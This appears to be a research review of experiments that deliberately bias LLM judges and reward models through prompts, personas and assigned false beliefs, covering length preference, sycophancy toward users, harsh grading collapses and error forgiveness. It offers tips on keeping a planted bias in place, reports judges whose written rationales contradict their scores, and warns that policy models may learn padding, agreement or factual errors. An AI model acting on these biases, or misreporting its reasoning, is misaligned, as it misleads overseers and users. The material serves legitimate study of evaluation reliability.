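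A later benchmark has the same difficulty. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs in which one answer meets a stated principle and the other doesn't. They kept only labels on which three human annotators agreed, which avoids the problem of models marking themselves. RewardAnything-8B scored 73.5%, but a conventional reward model, a scorer trained on human preferences that never sees the principle, scored 89.5%. Part of that gap probably arises because judges that compare answers had to be right in both orders. Even so, PrincipleBench can't show whether a judge follows the stated principle, because a scorer can do well without seeing it.

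*RewardAnything*'s system prompt adds a further limit by telling the judge to place the principle above "typical general preferences" but not to endorse harmful content. In one published example, the principle calls for gentle teasing and the user asks how to steal a PlayStation. The judge gave a serious refusal 1 out of 5 and a playful answer that began to list tools and steps 2 out of 5. However, in the ranking it returned with those scores, it put the refusal above the playful answer. Training on the scores instead of the ranking would therefore reward the playful answer over the refusal.

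### Newer judges on a single criterion

To follow a preference, a judge must recognise the favoured property and give it weight. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) tested recognition with 3,486 cases, in each of which a judge had to decide whether an answer met one criterion. The hard cases were those on which four judges disagreed but two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, then agreed with each other. People who checked 160 cases from the whole benchmark agreed with the labels 85% of the time.

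On the hard cases, where guessing would give 50%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. The cases were designed to be hard, so these scores understate ordinary performance, but they show that more recent judges can still misjudge whether an answer has the property they are told to favour. Judges also did better when they checked one criterion at a time than when they worked through a whole checklist, so a biasing instruction may work less reliably as one item in a long rubric.

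Qwen2.5-7B, the judge that rarely reversed its verdict when Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criterion, scored only 65.2% on the easy cases. This supports the view that it struggles with criteria in general. They also found that a classifier could predict its verdicts better than chance from the criterion's text alone. Some criteria are harder to meet, which may explain this, but a criterion's wording might also push a judge towards passing or failing whatever it reads.

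*RUBRICEVAL* updates RABench on recognition but doesn't replace it as a test of whether a judge changes its preferences on request. As late as October 2026, *AdaPRA* (2026) named *RewardAnything* as the closest earlier work on rubrics and principles. The judge in *AdaPRA* can also revise the rubric it receives, so it might edit the bias out of a deliberately biased prompt.

### Length: one instruction, different starting points

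Length is easier to study than agreement because a program can count words. *Judging the Judges* measured five judges' existing preferences with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score is the one described earlier for pairs that deserve a tie. Here it is the share of longer answers picked minus the share of shorter ones, with a maximum of +1. The last column is +1 minus the baseline.

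| Judge | Baseline length preference | Largest rise an instruction could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.12 |

Suppose that "prefer longer answers" adds 0.40 to both judges' scores, leaving Llama at +0.84 and Claude at +0.28. A policy model would have a much stronger incentive to pad its answers under Llama. If both judges instead ended at +0.84, the incentive would be the same under each, even though the instruction would have raised Claude's score by more than twice as much as Llama's. Researchers therefore need the change from the neutral prompt to compare how strongly the judges respond to the instruction, and the final score to predict what the policy model will learn.

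The baselines are rough estimates. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless it called most of the pairs ties. The strong preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are less likely to be chance. In a separate set of 25 pairs, each of the five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so none of them simply favoured brevity.

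Other measurements confirm that judges differ in how much they favour length to begin with. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork, a trained reward model, hardly did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. In simulated conversations the gain reached three places. Some of this could be sound judgement, because longer medical answers may contain more of what a patient needs. The padded pairs largely avoid that problem because padding adds words but no content.

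GPT-6 showed almost no preference for longer answers in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). Among 1,135 pairs of clearly different length, it picked the longer answer 49.4% of the time, and the longer answer was the correct choice 49.9% of the time. It was also about equally accurate whether the worse answer was less than half or more than twice as long as the better one. One answer in each pair was better, so these results don't show how GPT-6 would choose between two equally good answers. But if it has almost no length preference without a biasing instruction, nearly all of the preference measured with one would come from the instruction.

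Longer answers also tend to differ from shorter ones in other ways. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. If the longer answers in a test set also have more formatting, a judge that is only responding to layout could appear to follow the instruction "prefer longer answers".

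### Agreement: matched sets of answers

Agreement is harder to isolate because it depends on what the user said. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) built suitable answer sets by adding pressure from the user to factual questions with known answers. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, and in another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether the model is sure.

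For each question, the researchers generated 128 answers, telling the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 of them and to correct it in the other 64. Several public reward models scored all the answers. The quantity of interest is the gap between the two averages:

G(x) = average score of the 64 agreeing answers − average score of the 64 correcting answers

G was positive for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, which means that these scorers favoured agreement with a false belief on those questions without being told to. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. On the remaining questions the scorers favoured correction on average, so an instruction to favour agreement would have to reverse their preference in most cases.

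The same sets could test a prompted judge. A researcher would score all 128 answers under the neutral prompt and again under the biasing instruction, then subtract the neutral gap between the group averages from the gap under the instruction. This is the paired effect D(x) with group averages in place of single answers, which makes it much less noisy. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of two points, the gap has a standard error of about 0.35 points, compared with 2.8 for a single pair of answers. Suppose a judge favours agreement on 35 of 100 questions under the neutral prompt and on 80 under the instruction. It then switched to favouring agreement on at least 45 of the 65 questions where it had not done so before.

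A rise in G wouldn't be enough to show that the judge is rewarding agreement, because every agreeing answer in these sets is also wrong. A judge that had started to reward errors would produce the same result. Two additions would help separate the explanations:

- Score the same answers after the bare question, with the user's belief removed. The wrong answers no longer agree with anyone, so the instruction shouldn't raise their scores.
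- Include questions on which the user is right. A judge that favours agreement should now favour the correct answers more strongly.

A model told to endorse a mistake may also write in a different tone or at a different length than one told to correct it, which could distort the comparison.

Part of a judge's starting preference may come from human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, counting agreement with both true and false claims. In three datasets, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Reward models trained on these two datasets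 could therefore start with opposite preferences on the questions where agreement does the most harm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also come closest to directly testing a judge told to favour agreement. For each of 20 flattery-prone values, selected from 3,602, they compared a rubric emphasising the value with one suppressing it. After training, policy models scored with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those scored with the suppressing ones. For randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. However, the rubrics targeted qualities such as empathy, and they were compared with opposite rubrics instead of neutral ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of simply telling a judge to favour agreement.

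No published experiment appears to have instructed a judge in one line to favour agreement or flattery and compared its verdicts with those under a neutral prompt on matched answers. For length, the nearest equivalent is a set of length-first principles that *RewardAnything* tested on a single judge, its own model trained to follow principles. An ordinary judge may well follow such instructions less closely.

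## Telling a judge to be harsh, lenient or blind to certain errors

Instructions to favour agreement have not been directly tested, but instructions to grade harshly have, in a large study. Habibullah and colleagues ran the same models on the same exam papers with and without the "HARSH teaching assistant" preamble mentioned earlier. They wanted accurate grading, not a biased judge, but their experiment still compares I₁ with I₀.

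### One preamble and 17 models

The computer vision exam was worth 35 points before bonuses, and 570 students took it. Two human graders marked each submission independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. A model's error is the average gap between its total and the mean of the two human totals. A model with an error below 2.61 is closer to that mean, on average, than the graders were to each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because averaging the two graders' totals cancels some of their noise.

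The main test used 17 open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), with 7 billion to 480 billion parameters. Under the neutral preamble, their errors ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 points. Under the strict one, 14 of the 17 had errors above 8 points, which the researchers count as a collapse. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average score of 0.56 out of 35.

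Larger models were not consistently more robust. The error rose sevenfold for Mistral-Small-24B and nearly fourfold for GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. It stayed below 8 for the two largest models, but both belong to the Qwen family, so size may not be the reason.

A judge's actual bias can exceed the intended bias as well as fall short of it. These collapses went well beyond the preamble's instructions, which reserved the "minimum defensible score" for work that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric, and banned partial credit only for tasks that don't run. The human graders' scores averaged about 26 out of 35, so much of the work was sound. The models also had no direct evidence of whether code ran, because the researchers stripped all outputs from the students' notebooks and executed nothing. In one case, both human graders gave a student the full 12 points on the first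 question and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0.

### Which words did the damage

Habibullah and colleagues tested three models with different combinations of the strict preamble's three sentences to find out which sentences mattered. The table shows the errors, where 26 means that the model gave everyone zero.

| Preamble | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
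| "Harsh" sentence alone | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| "Harsh" + minimum score | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| "Harsh" + no partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| All three sentences | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

Calling the model harsh raised each error by less than two points. Adding the ban on partial credit made two of the three models stop grading. The demand for minimum scores harmed the Qwen model's grading more than the ban did, so which sentence has the larger effect depends on the model.

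In the reverse test, the researchers kept both rules about credit and changed only the adjective. Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25.05 when the preamble called it a "FAIR" teaching assistant. Across five models, switching between "strict", "rigorous" and "fair" changed the error by 0.94 to 2.15 points, in no consistent direction. Two other preambles asked for rigorous or exacting grading but included neither rule, and each pushed only 2 of 13 models past the cut-off.

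In a biasing instruction, an explicit scoring rule is likely to move a judge much further than an adjective describing its character, but the rule is also harder to control. Telling the judge to be "harsh" produced a small shift, while "harsh, with no partial credit" resulted in no grading at all.

### Different failures behind similar errors

You can't tell how a model failed from the size of its error. Under the strict preamble, Gemma-3-27B had an error of 11.55 and gave no zeros on the first question. GLM-4-32B had a lower error, 9.66, but gave zero to 273 of the 570 students on that question.

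To separate the patterns, Habibullah and colleagues took the students with a zero on the first question and counted how many still earned marks on the second. They did this for the 17 open-weight models and two of Google's Gemini models, and found three patterns:

- Five models gave zeros across the board. At most 15% of the students with a zero on the first question got anything on the second.
- Five models wiped out the first question for many students but kept grading, so that 51% to 77% of those students earned marks on the second.
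- Nine models gave few zeros and simply marked lower.

Models that gave zero on single questions sometimes wrote rationales that contradicted the score. The researchers read the rationales of two of these models by hand. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on the first question, and in 86 of those cases (20%) its rationale listed partial credit. For Qwen3-Coder-30B the share was 43%. The most extreme example is the student with full marks from both human graders, for whom the points in the model's rationale added up to 10. Someone who checked a biased judge by reading its rationales could conclude that it had ignored the ban on partial credit, even though the scores used for training had followed it.

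Deleting the prompt's breakdown of points for each part of a task increased the error of all five models tested, for example from 13.52 to 19.94 for Llama-3.3-70B. This counts against one natural explanation, that the ban conflicts with the breakdown and the model follows the breakdown in its rationale but the ban in its score. If that were so, deleting the breakdown should have reduced the error. The breakdown may have kept scores higher by giving the model subtotals to add. The test isn't decisive, though, because the rubric itself stayed in the prompt, and on a second exam deleting the breakdown increased the error of only two of the five models.

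Having the judge grade one line of the rubric at a time did little to offset the harsh rule either. The researchers tested this with four models on the first 100 students. Only GLM-4-32B improved much, with its error falling from 8.90 to 5.01. Mistral-Small-24B's error went from 27.25 to 26.27, and Llama-3.1-8B gave no credit on any line.

### Smaller shifts in closed models

Closed models, which outsiders can use only through the provider's service, kept grading when given the same wording. The table gives their errors on the computer vision exam, then the change in the average mark relative to the neutral preamble. That change is the difference between two of the study's signed errors, because the human marks cancel out in the subtraction.

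| Model | Error: neutral | Error: strict | Error: lenient | Mark change: strict | Mark change: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 2.25 | −2.60 | +2.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 2.69 | −2.36 | +5.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | – | −1.78 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 1.79 | −1.27 | +1.64 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 4.49 | −3.66 | +5.79 |

The strict preamble lowered the average mark by 1.3 to 3.7 points, or 4% to 10% of the scale. A drop of this size is arguably more useful for deliberate biasing than a collapse to zero, because a policy model can't learn which answers are better if they all get the same mark.

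Error is the wrong measure of a deliberate bias, as the last column shows. The lenient preamble made GPT-5.4 more accurate only because the model had been marking 4.45 points too low. The preamble raised its marks by 5.45 points, more than twice as much as the strict preamble lowered them. In all four models that received both preambles, the lenient one changed the marks more than the strict one did.

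### The same words on a second exam

Habibullah and colleagues repeated the test on a machine learning exam from another course at the same university. The exam had 1,038 students and a scale of about 65 points, and human graders differed by 5.13 points on average. The strict preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B again gave every student zero, and three others exceeded a collapse threshold scaled up for this exam. The other seven models became more accurate.

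The strict preamble lowered the marks of two Qwen models by 12 to 13 points, but only one became more accurate. Qwen3-Coder-30B had been too generous under the neutral preamble, marking 10.4 points above the human graders. Under the strict one it marked 1.6 points below them, and its error halved from 11.12 to 5.58. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was only 0.2 points below the humans under the neutral preamble, so the same shift left it 13.1 points below them and almost tripled its error, from 4.57 to 13.24.

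Among the 16 models that kept grading, those that had over-marked most under the neutral preamble tended to gain the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.73 between over-marking and the change in error. On the computer vision exam, no model had over-marked by more than 1.68 points, and none improved.

The researchers conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the exam, which is true of accuracy but not of the marks themselves. On the machine learning exam, the strict preamble made all 17 models give lower average marks, as intended, but the size of the drop was unpredictable, ranging from 6 to 40 points. The researchers call Qwen3-235B indifferent to the preamble because its error changed by only 0.22, but the average mark it gave fell by 7.1 points, from 3.7 above the human average to 3.4 below.

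### Training that removes the effect

Habibullah and colleagues then fine-tuned five of the smaller open-weight models, with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and trained the models to match the average of the two human marks. For students held out from training, the mean error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the computer vision exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine learning exam.

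Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the models' sensitivity to the harsh preambles. Before fine-tuning, the strict preamble raised the error of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the computer vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81. Afterwards, the error was 1.89 with the neutral preamble and 1.85 with the strict one. Across all five models, both exams and three harsh preambles, the largest increase after fine-tuning was 0.32 points.

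The lenient preamble kept more of its effect. It raised the error of the fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B by 1.02 points on one exam and 1.81 on the other, compared with at most 0.39 for the other four models. Some effect of the harsh preambles may also be hidden, because the fine-tuned models were slightly generous under the neutral one. A small drop in marks could take a model from just above the human average to just below it without changing its error, though a large drop would have shown up in the error.

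A well-tuned grader may therefore resist deliberate biasing too. But the training in *RewardAnything* made a small model follow stated principles more closely. This is probably because its judge saw many different principles and had to read each one to rank answers correctly, whereas the exam graders learned one marking standard for which the preamble was irrelevant. For researchers who want to bias a judge through its prompt, a general-purpose model, or one trained on varied instructions, is probably a better starting point than a specialist grader.

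### Strict and lenient judges that confer

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harsh judge and a lenient one cancel out each other's biases when they discuss their scores. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The strict prompt for essays told the judge to assume the essay had flaws and to give no more than 3 without specific evidence of quality. The lenient prompt told it to give at least 3 unless there were obvious flaws.

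The two judges first scored the text separately. They then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own, for four rounds, and the final score was the average of their two scores. The table shows mean scores across the six models. The lenient judge's means are calculated from its published distance from the human scores.

| Scorer | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.49 | 4.29 |
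| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| One lenient judge | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict and lenient judges after conferring | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges after conferring | 3.25 | 3.96 |

On essays, the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges' solo scores was 3.15, but the pair ended at 2.90 after conferring. On summaries, the midpoint was 3.95 and the pair ended at 3.83. The lenient judge therefore moved further toward the strict one than the strict one moved toward it. Two neutral judges who conferred ended close to where a single one did, so discussion alone doesn't explain the difference.

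Song and colleagues also report that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect on essays, with shifts of +0.086 and −0.754. Those shifts are measured from the human scores, and the neutral judge already scored essays lower than the humans did. Relative to the neutral judge, the strict prompt lowered essay scores by about 0.6 and the lenient one raised them by about 0.2. On summaries, the two prompts moved scores by roughly 0.3 in opposite directions. The summary figures need some caution because the supposedly neutral prompt for that task already called the judge "strict and consistent". Even so, leniency had an effect here, as it did in the exam study.

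Whether a harsh judge's bias can be offset seems to depend on which judge decides the final grade. Habibullah and colleagues had a third judge, given the neutral preamble, settle disagreements between a strict grade and a neutral grade for the same work. On the first 100 students, this cut Mistral-Small-24B's error from 27.25 to 3.13, about the same as with the neutral preamble alone. A researcher who wants to keep a harsh bias should therefore not have a neutral judge review the scores.

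The strict prompt in *Beyond Consensus* changed the level of the scores much more than their order. The strict judge's average rank correlation with human scores on essays was 0.499, compared with 0.504 for the neutral judge. Lowering all scores by about the same amount would matter little in training that compares answers.

But harsh instructions don't always lower scores so evenly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an article on a University of Idaho website, Overton had GPT-OSS 120B rate explanations from four models, including itself, on nine criteria, then added three lines to the prompt asking for a "harsh but fair" evaluator. Ratings for relevance stayed at or just below the maximum of 5. For coherence, three models lost 0.39 to 0.53 points, while the judge's own explanations lost 1.23 and fell from roughly level with the others to clearly last. The added lines had in effect biased the judge against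 one model's answers. The test used one judge and one task, and the original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations.

### Planting an error to see whether the judge forgives it

The instruction "Do not deduct marks for mistakes about geography or distance" is narrower than a request for leniency. A judge that follows it should ignore those mistakes but still deduct marks for others, so a test has to measure both.

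One way is to start with a good answer y and make two copies, adding a geography error to one and an arithmetic error to the other. The judge scores all three versions under the neutral prompt and under the biasing instruction. For an error of type e, the deduction under instruction I is

d(e, I) = J(x, y | I) − J(x, yₑ | I)

where yₑ is the copy with the error. The share of the deduction that the instruction removes is

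Forgiveness(e) = 1 − d(e, I₁) ÷ d(e, I₀)

The table shows some possible results, using invented deductions.

| What the judge does | Geography deduction | Arithmetic deduction | Geography forgiven | Arithmetic forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores under the neutral prompt | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| Follows the instruction | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Disregards it | 3 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Becomes more lenient in general | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
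| Stops checking facts | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If a test contained only geography errors, the judge in the last row would appear to follow its instructions perfectly. A policy model trained on that judge's scores could learn to make factual errors on any subject, and an auditor looking for a flaw in geography would have an incomplete description of the problem.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that an ordinary judge, too, is valid only if it keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged intact and changes it when a minimal edit alters that quality. If a judge is told to overlook geography, geography errors should no longer affect its verdict, but all other errors should still count as before.

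The test only works if the judge deducts something under the neutral prompt. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), spelling errors barely affected a language-model-based system's scores until about 35% of characters were wrong. Telling such a system to ignore spelling would change almost nothing, because there would be hardly any deduction to remove. Forgiveness would also be a ratio of two tiny numbers, so researchers should average the deductions over many answers before dividing, and leave out error types that the judge doesn't penalise under the neutral prompt.

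It is also hard to plant just one kind of error. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to damage essays on one scoring criterion while holding the others constant. The version with bad spelling and punctuation also lost the capital letters at the start of sentences, which a judge might treat as a grammar problem. If a judge told to ignore spelling still took marks off that essay, it might be following its instruction. Human checks of the planted errors would help, as would using several different errors of each type.

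### Whether judges can single out one type of error

In the nearest published experiment, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models graded 60 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, along with 180 altered versions. The prompt told them not to penalise "grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style". The experiment can measure the deductions that remained despite this instruction, but not how much the instruction reduced them, because every grading used the same prompt. A model that would have ignored spelling anyway would produce the same results as one that followed the instruction. Repeating the 480 gradings without the instruction would measure its effect.

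PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues built for *RLBFF*, offers indirect evidence on whether judges can attend to one quality at a time. It uses seven criteria. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each scorer got right on each criterion. It covers the two scorers compared earlier and Wang and colleagues' own scorer, which is given the criterion.

| Criterion | Conventional model | Scorer given the criterion | RewardAnything-8B |
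|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 84.4 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 91.5 | 89.4 | 61.7 |
| Relevance | 89.8 | 94.9 | 62.7 |
| No repetition | 89.7 | 100 | 82.1 |
| Correct language | 83.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Essential information | 88.8 | 92.1 | 80.9 |
| All requirements met | 90.7 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Overall | 89.5 | 91.6 | 73.5 |

Giving the scorer the criterion added only 2.1 points overall. The largest gain was for repetition, and on factual accuracy the scorer did slightly worse than it did without the criterion. A general sense of quality is apparently enough to judge most of these pairs. A stricter benchmark would pair an accurate but repetitive answer with an inaccurate but concise one and have the scorer judge each quality separately.

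PrincipleBench also tests whether a scorer can look for a quality, which is a different ability from disregarding one. A judge told to ignore factual errors might identify every one correctly and still lower its score because of them.

Human graders have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the scores for others. The essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters* tested language models for it by checking whether scores for separate traits moved together more than the essays' overall quality explained. The judges showed clearly more halo than one group of trained human raters and about as much as another, but the size of the measured effect varied greatly with the statistical calibration, even for the same human raters. If judges do have a halo effect, forgiving one error could raise their scores on other criteria, and this would show up in the planted-error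 test as forgiveness of the arithmetic mistake.

Judges also overlook errors without being told to, and apply standards they weren't given. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of both. One rubric required similar software tests to be merged, and GPT-5.4 passed the work after seeing some merged tests, although repetitive ones remained. Another required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. A judge with a firm unwritten standard for spelling or factual accuracy might keep applying it regardless of its prompt, much as safety judges tend to keep their own standards of what is harmful.

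Leaving a criterion out of the rubric may be a more dependable way to make a judge blind to one type of error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges assess one criterion at a time in the main runs, partly to avoid halo effects. With this set-up, researchers could omit the geography criterion so that no part of the score depends directly on it. The omission would be as easy to document as a biasing instruction, but it wouldn't guarantee blindness, because a judge assessing clarity or usefulness might still mark an answer down for putting a city in the wrong country.

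## Giving a judge a persona or a prior belief

With a persona such as the retired teacher who is certain that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the judge has to infer how to score the answers. It might mark answer B down for contradicting the teacher's belief, or it might reasonably decide that a good teacher rewards a well-argued answer he disagrees with. The persona also brings traits that the prompt didn't request, such as strictness about grammar or patience with beginners.

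A persona makes the intended bias harder to state than a direct instruction does. Anyone can predict which of two answers should gain from "prefer longer answers", but readers may disagree about which one a teacher would prefer. One remedy is to have several people read the persona and independently predict which answer in each test pair the character would prefer. The pairs they agree on define the intended bias, and the share they disagree on measures how vague the prompt is.

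Giving a judge a belief but no character falls between giving it a rule and giving it a persona. The judge still has to work out what the belief implies for its verdicts, but it has a definite claim to start from.

### An assigned belief on ten scientific topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measures how reliably judges draw such consequences, in experiments covering more than 75,000 model decisions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and exoplanets. The system prompt gave the judge a general belief, for example that humans have never built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and told it to "respond authentically from this perspective". The judge then chose between two specific statements. For this belief, one statement was that the United States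 banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the other was that the country funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

The judge's first verdict matched its assigned belief 87.0% of the time (90.7% for true beliefs and 83.3% for false ones). The figure for false beliefs is more informative, because models usually pick the true statement anyway. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. The last column is for the second verdict, which the judge gave after reading a debate about the two statements.

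| Judge | No belief | True belief | False belief | False belief, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 99.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 89.9 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 77.0 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 81.0 | 25.2 | 32.5 |
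| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 81.5 | 44.7 | 13.5 |

A judge that fully complied with a false belief would flip every verdict it gets right without that belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped at least 96% of those verdicts, while the net change for Qwen2.5-7B was only about a third of them.

These numbers probably overstate how well a belief would work in an ordinary judge's prompt. The judge had only two options and had no rubric to weigh against the belief. Some of the false statements also contain the general belief almost word for word. The one about a European fusion laboratory ends with the claim that controlled fusion "has not yet been achieved". A judge can match that to its system prompt with hardly any inference, and most chatbot answers don't contain such an obvious cue.

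The judges were also more consistent than people. In the same project, 507 human participants reported their general beliefs and then chose between the specific statements. Their choices matched their beliefs 67.3% of the time. Most knew little about the topics, so they may not have held the beliefs firmly. Still, a judge with an assigned misconception would probably bias a policy model's training more uniformly than human raters with the same misconception.

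### Characters without a stated belief

With the three smallest judges, the researchers also tested whether a persona could replace or strengthen the stated belief. One method added five demographic attributes to the prompt, picked at random from lists of disabilities, religions, races, genders and political affiliations.

Another method, persona capping, acts on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers had each model answer 50 science questions in the role of, say, an astronomer or someone with a lifelong fear of flying. Subtracting the average activations of the model's ordinary answers gave a direction v for that character. While the model judged, they applied this rule at eight consecutive layers:

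h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far it points in the character's direction, and τ is the minimum allowed value of ⟨h, v⟩. The rule leaves h unchanged unless ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, in which case it adds the missing amount so the model can't drift too far out of character.

The next table shows how often the first verdict matched the intended belief, averaged over the three models. A judge unaffected by its assignment would score 50%, because half the assignments were true and half false.

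| Method | Verdicts matching the intended belief (%) |
|---|---|
| Capping alone | 58.0 |
| Belief and capping | 75.6 |
| Belief alone | 76.3 |
| Belief and demographic attributes | 77.9 |
| All three | 79.0 |

The four methods that state the belief don't differ by more than chance, so nearly all of the effect came from the stated belief. This fits the exam results, where adding a rule about credit usually had a much larger effect than calling the grader "harsh". But this is a weak test of what a well-chosen character could add, because random demographic attributes have little to do with supersonic aircraft.

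The researchers chose the characters for capping by guessing who believes what. They put physicists, engineers and an atheist biologist on the true side, and several religious characters, pessimists and artists on the false side. The models' answers only partly matched these guesses. Capping towards the false-side characters raised the share of cases in which Llama picked the false statement from 25.6%, with no character, to 34.3%. For Gemma, the share rose from 27.7% to 76.9%.

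Capping Gemma towards the knowledgeable characters should have made it more accurate, but its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 61.5%. *Bias Runs Deep*, the 2023 paper by Gupta and colleagues that supplied the demographic attributes, had already shown that personas of this kind can affect a model's basic reasoning ability. A judge given a fear of flying might therefore also get worse at checking arithmetic, and a test that used only questions about aircraft would miss this.

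Four versions of the prompt can separate the effect of a character from that of a belief: neutral, character only, belief only, and both. Suppose that on the Great Wall question, answer A trails B by 5 points under the neutral prompt and by 4 when the judge is a retired teacher. A leads by 1 with the belief alone and by 4 with both. The character then improves A's margin by 1 point, the belief improves it by 6, and combining them adds another 2. Running the same four prompts on answers about unrelated subjects would reveal unintended effects.

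### Whether arguments undo the belief

Answers often include arguments for their claims. Answer B, for example, explains why the claim about the Wall is false. A judge that gives up its assigned belief when it reads a good argument would be a poor source of biased rewards.

In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements for three rounds. No judge with a false belief came close to the accuracy it had without one (see the last column of the first table). Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but was still wrong four times out of five. GPT-5.2 and Qwen became less accurate, so the debate seems to have given them more reasons for the belief they already had. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Human participants with false beliefs went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, but there were only 45 of them, too few to rule out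 chance.

Much of the shift in the small models' judgments came from the order of the arguments rather than their quality. Even without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. When assigned a false belief, Llama and Gemma improved only when the correct side came first.

The prompt may explain some of the stubbornness. It told judges to rely only on their prior belief and the arguments, not general knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that judges may have found these instructions contradictory. Someone who wants a persistent bias could presumably keep the ban on general knowledge and drop the permission to reconsider.

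Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from its assigned belief more easily when it heard a single advocate than when it heard a debate. The advocate defended the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the other half. The judge's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% with a true one. A judge that scores one answer at a time also sees only one side, so an assigned belief may influence it less than it influences a judge comparing two opposing answers. However, only the debate prompt reminded the judge of its first verdict, which could explain some of the difference. But judges in the panel experiments also moved towards their assigned beliefs after a debate, without such a reminder in their prompts.

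Discussion among judges had the opposite effect. In panels of three Claude judges, those with false beliefs rose from 3.9% to 15.3% correct after discussion, and those with true beliefs fell from 97.1% to 84.7%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, whether or not they were right.

The assigned belief also affected how confident the judges were. In the panel experiments, judges were about 10 points more confident on a 100-point scale when their verdict agreed with the belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. If researchers turned this confidence into a reward, the bias would affect the size of the reward as well as which answer wins.

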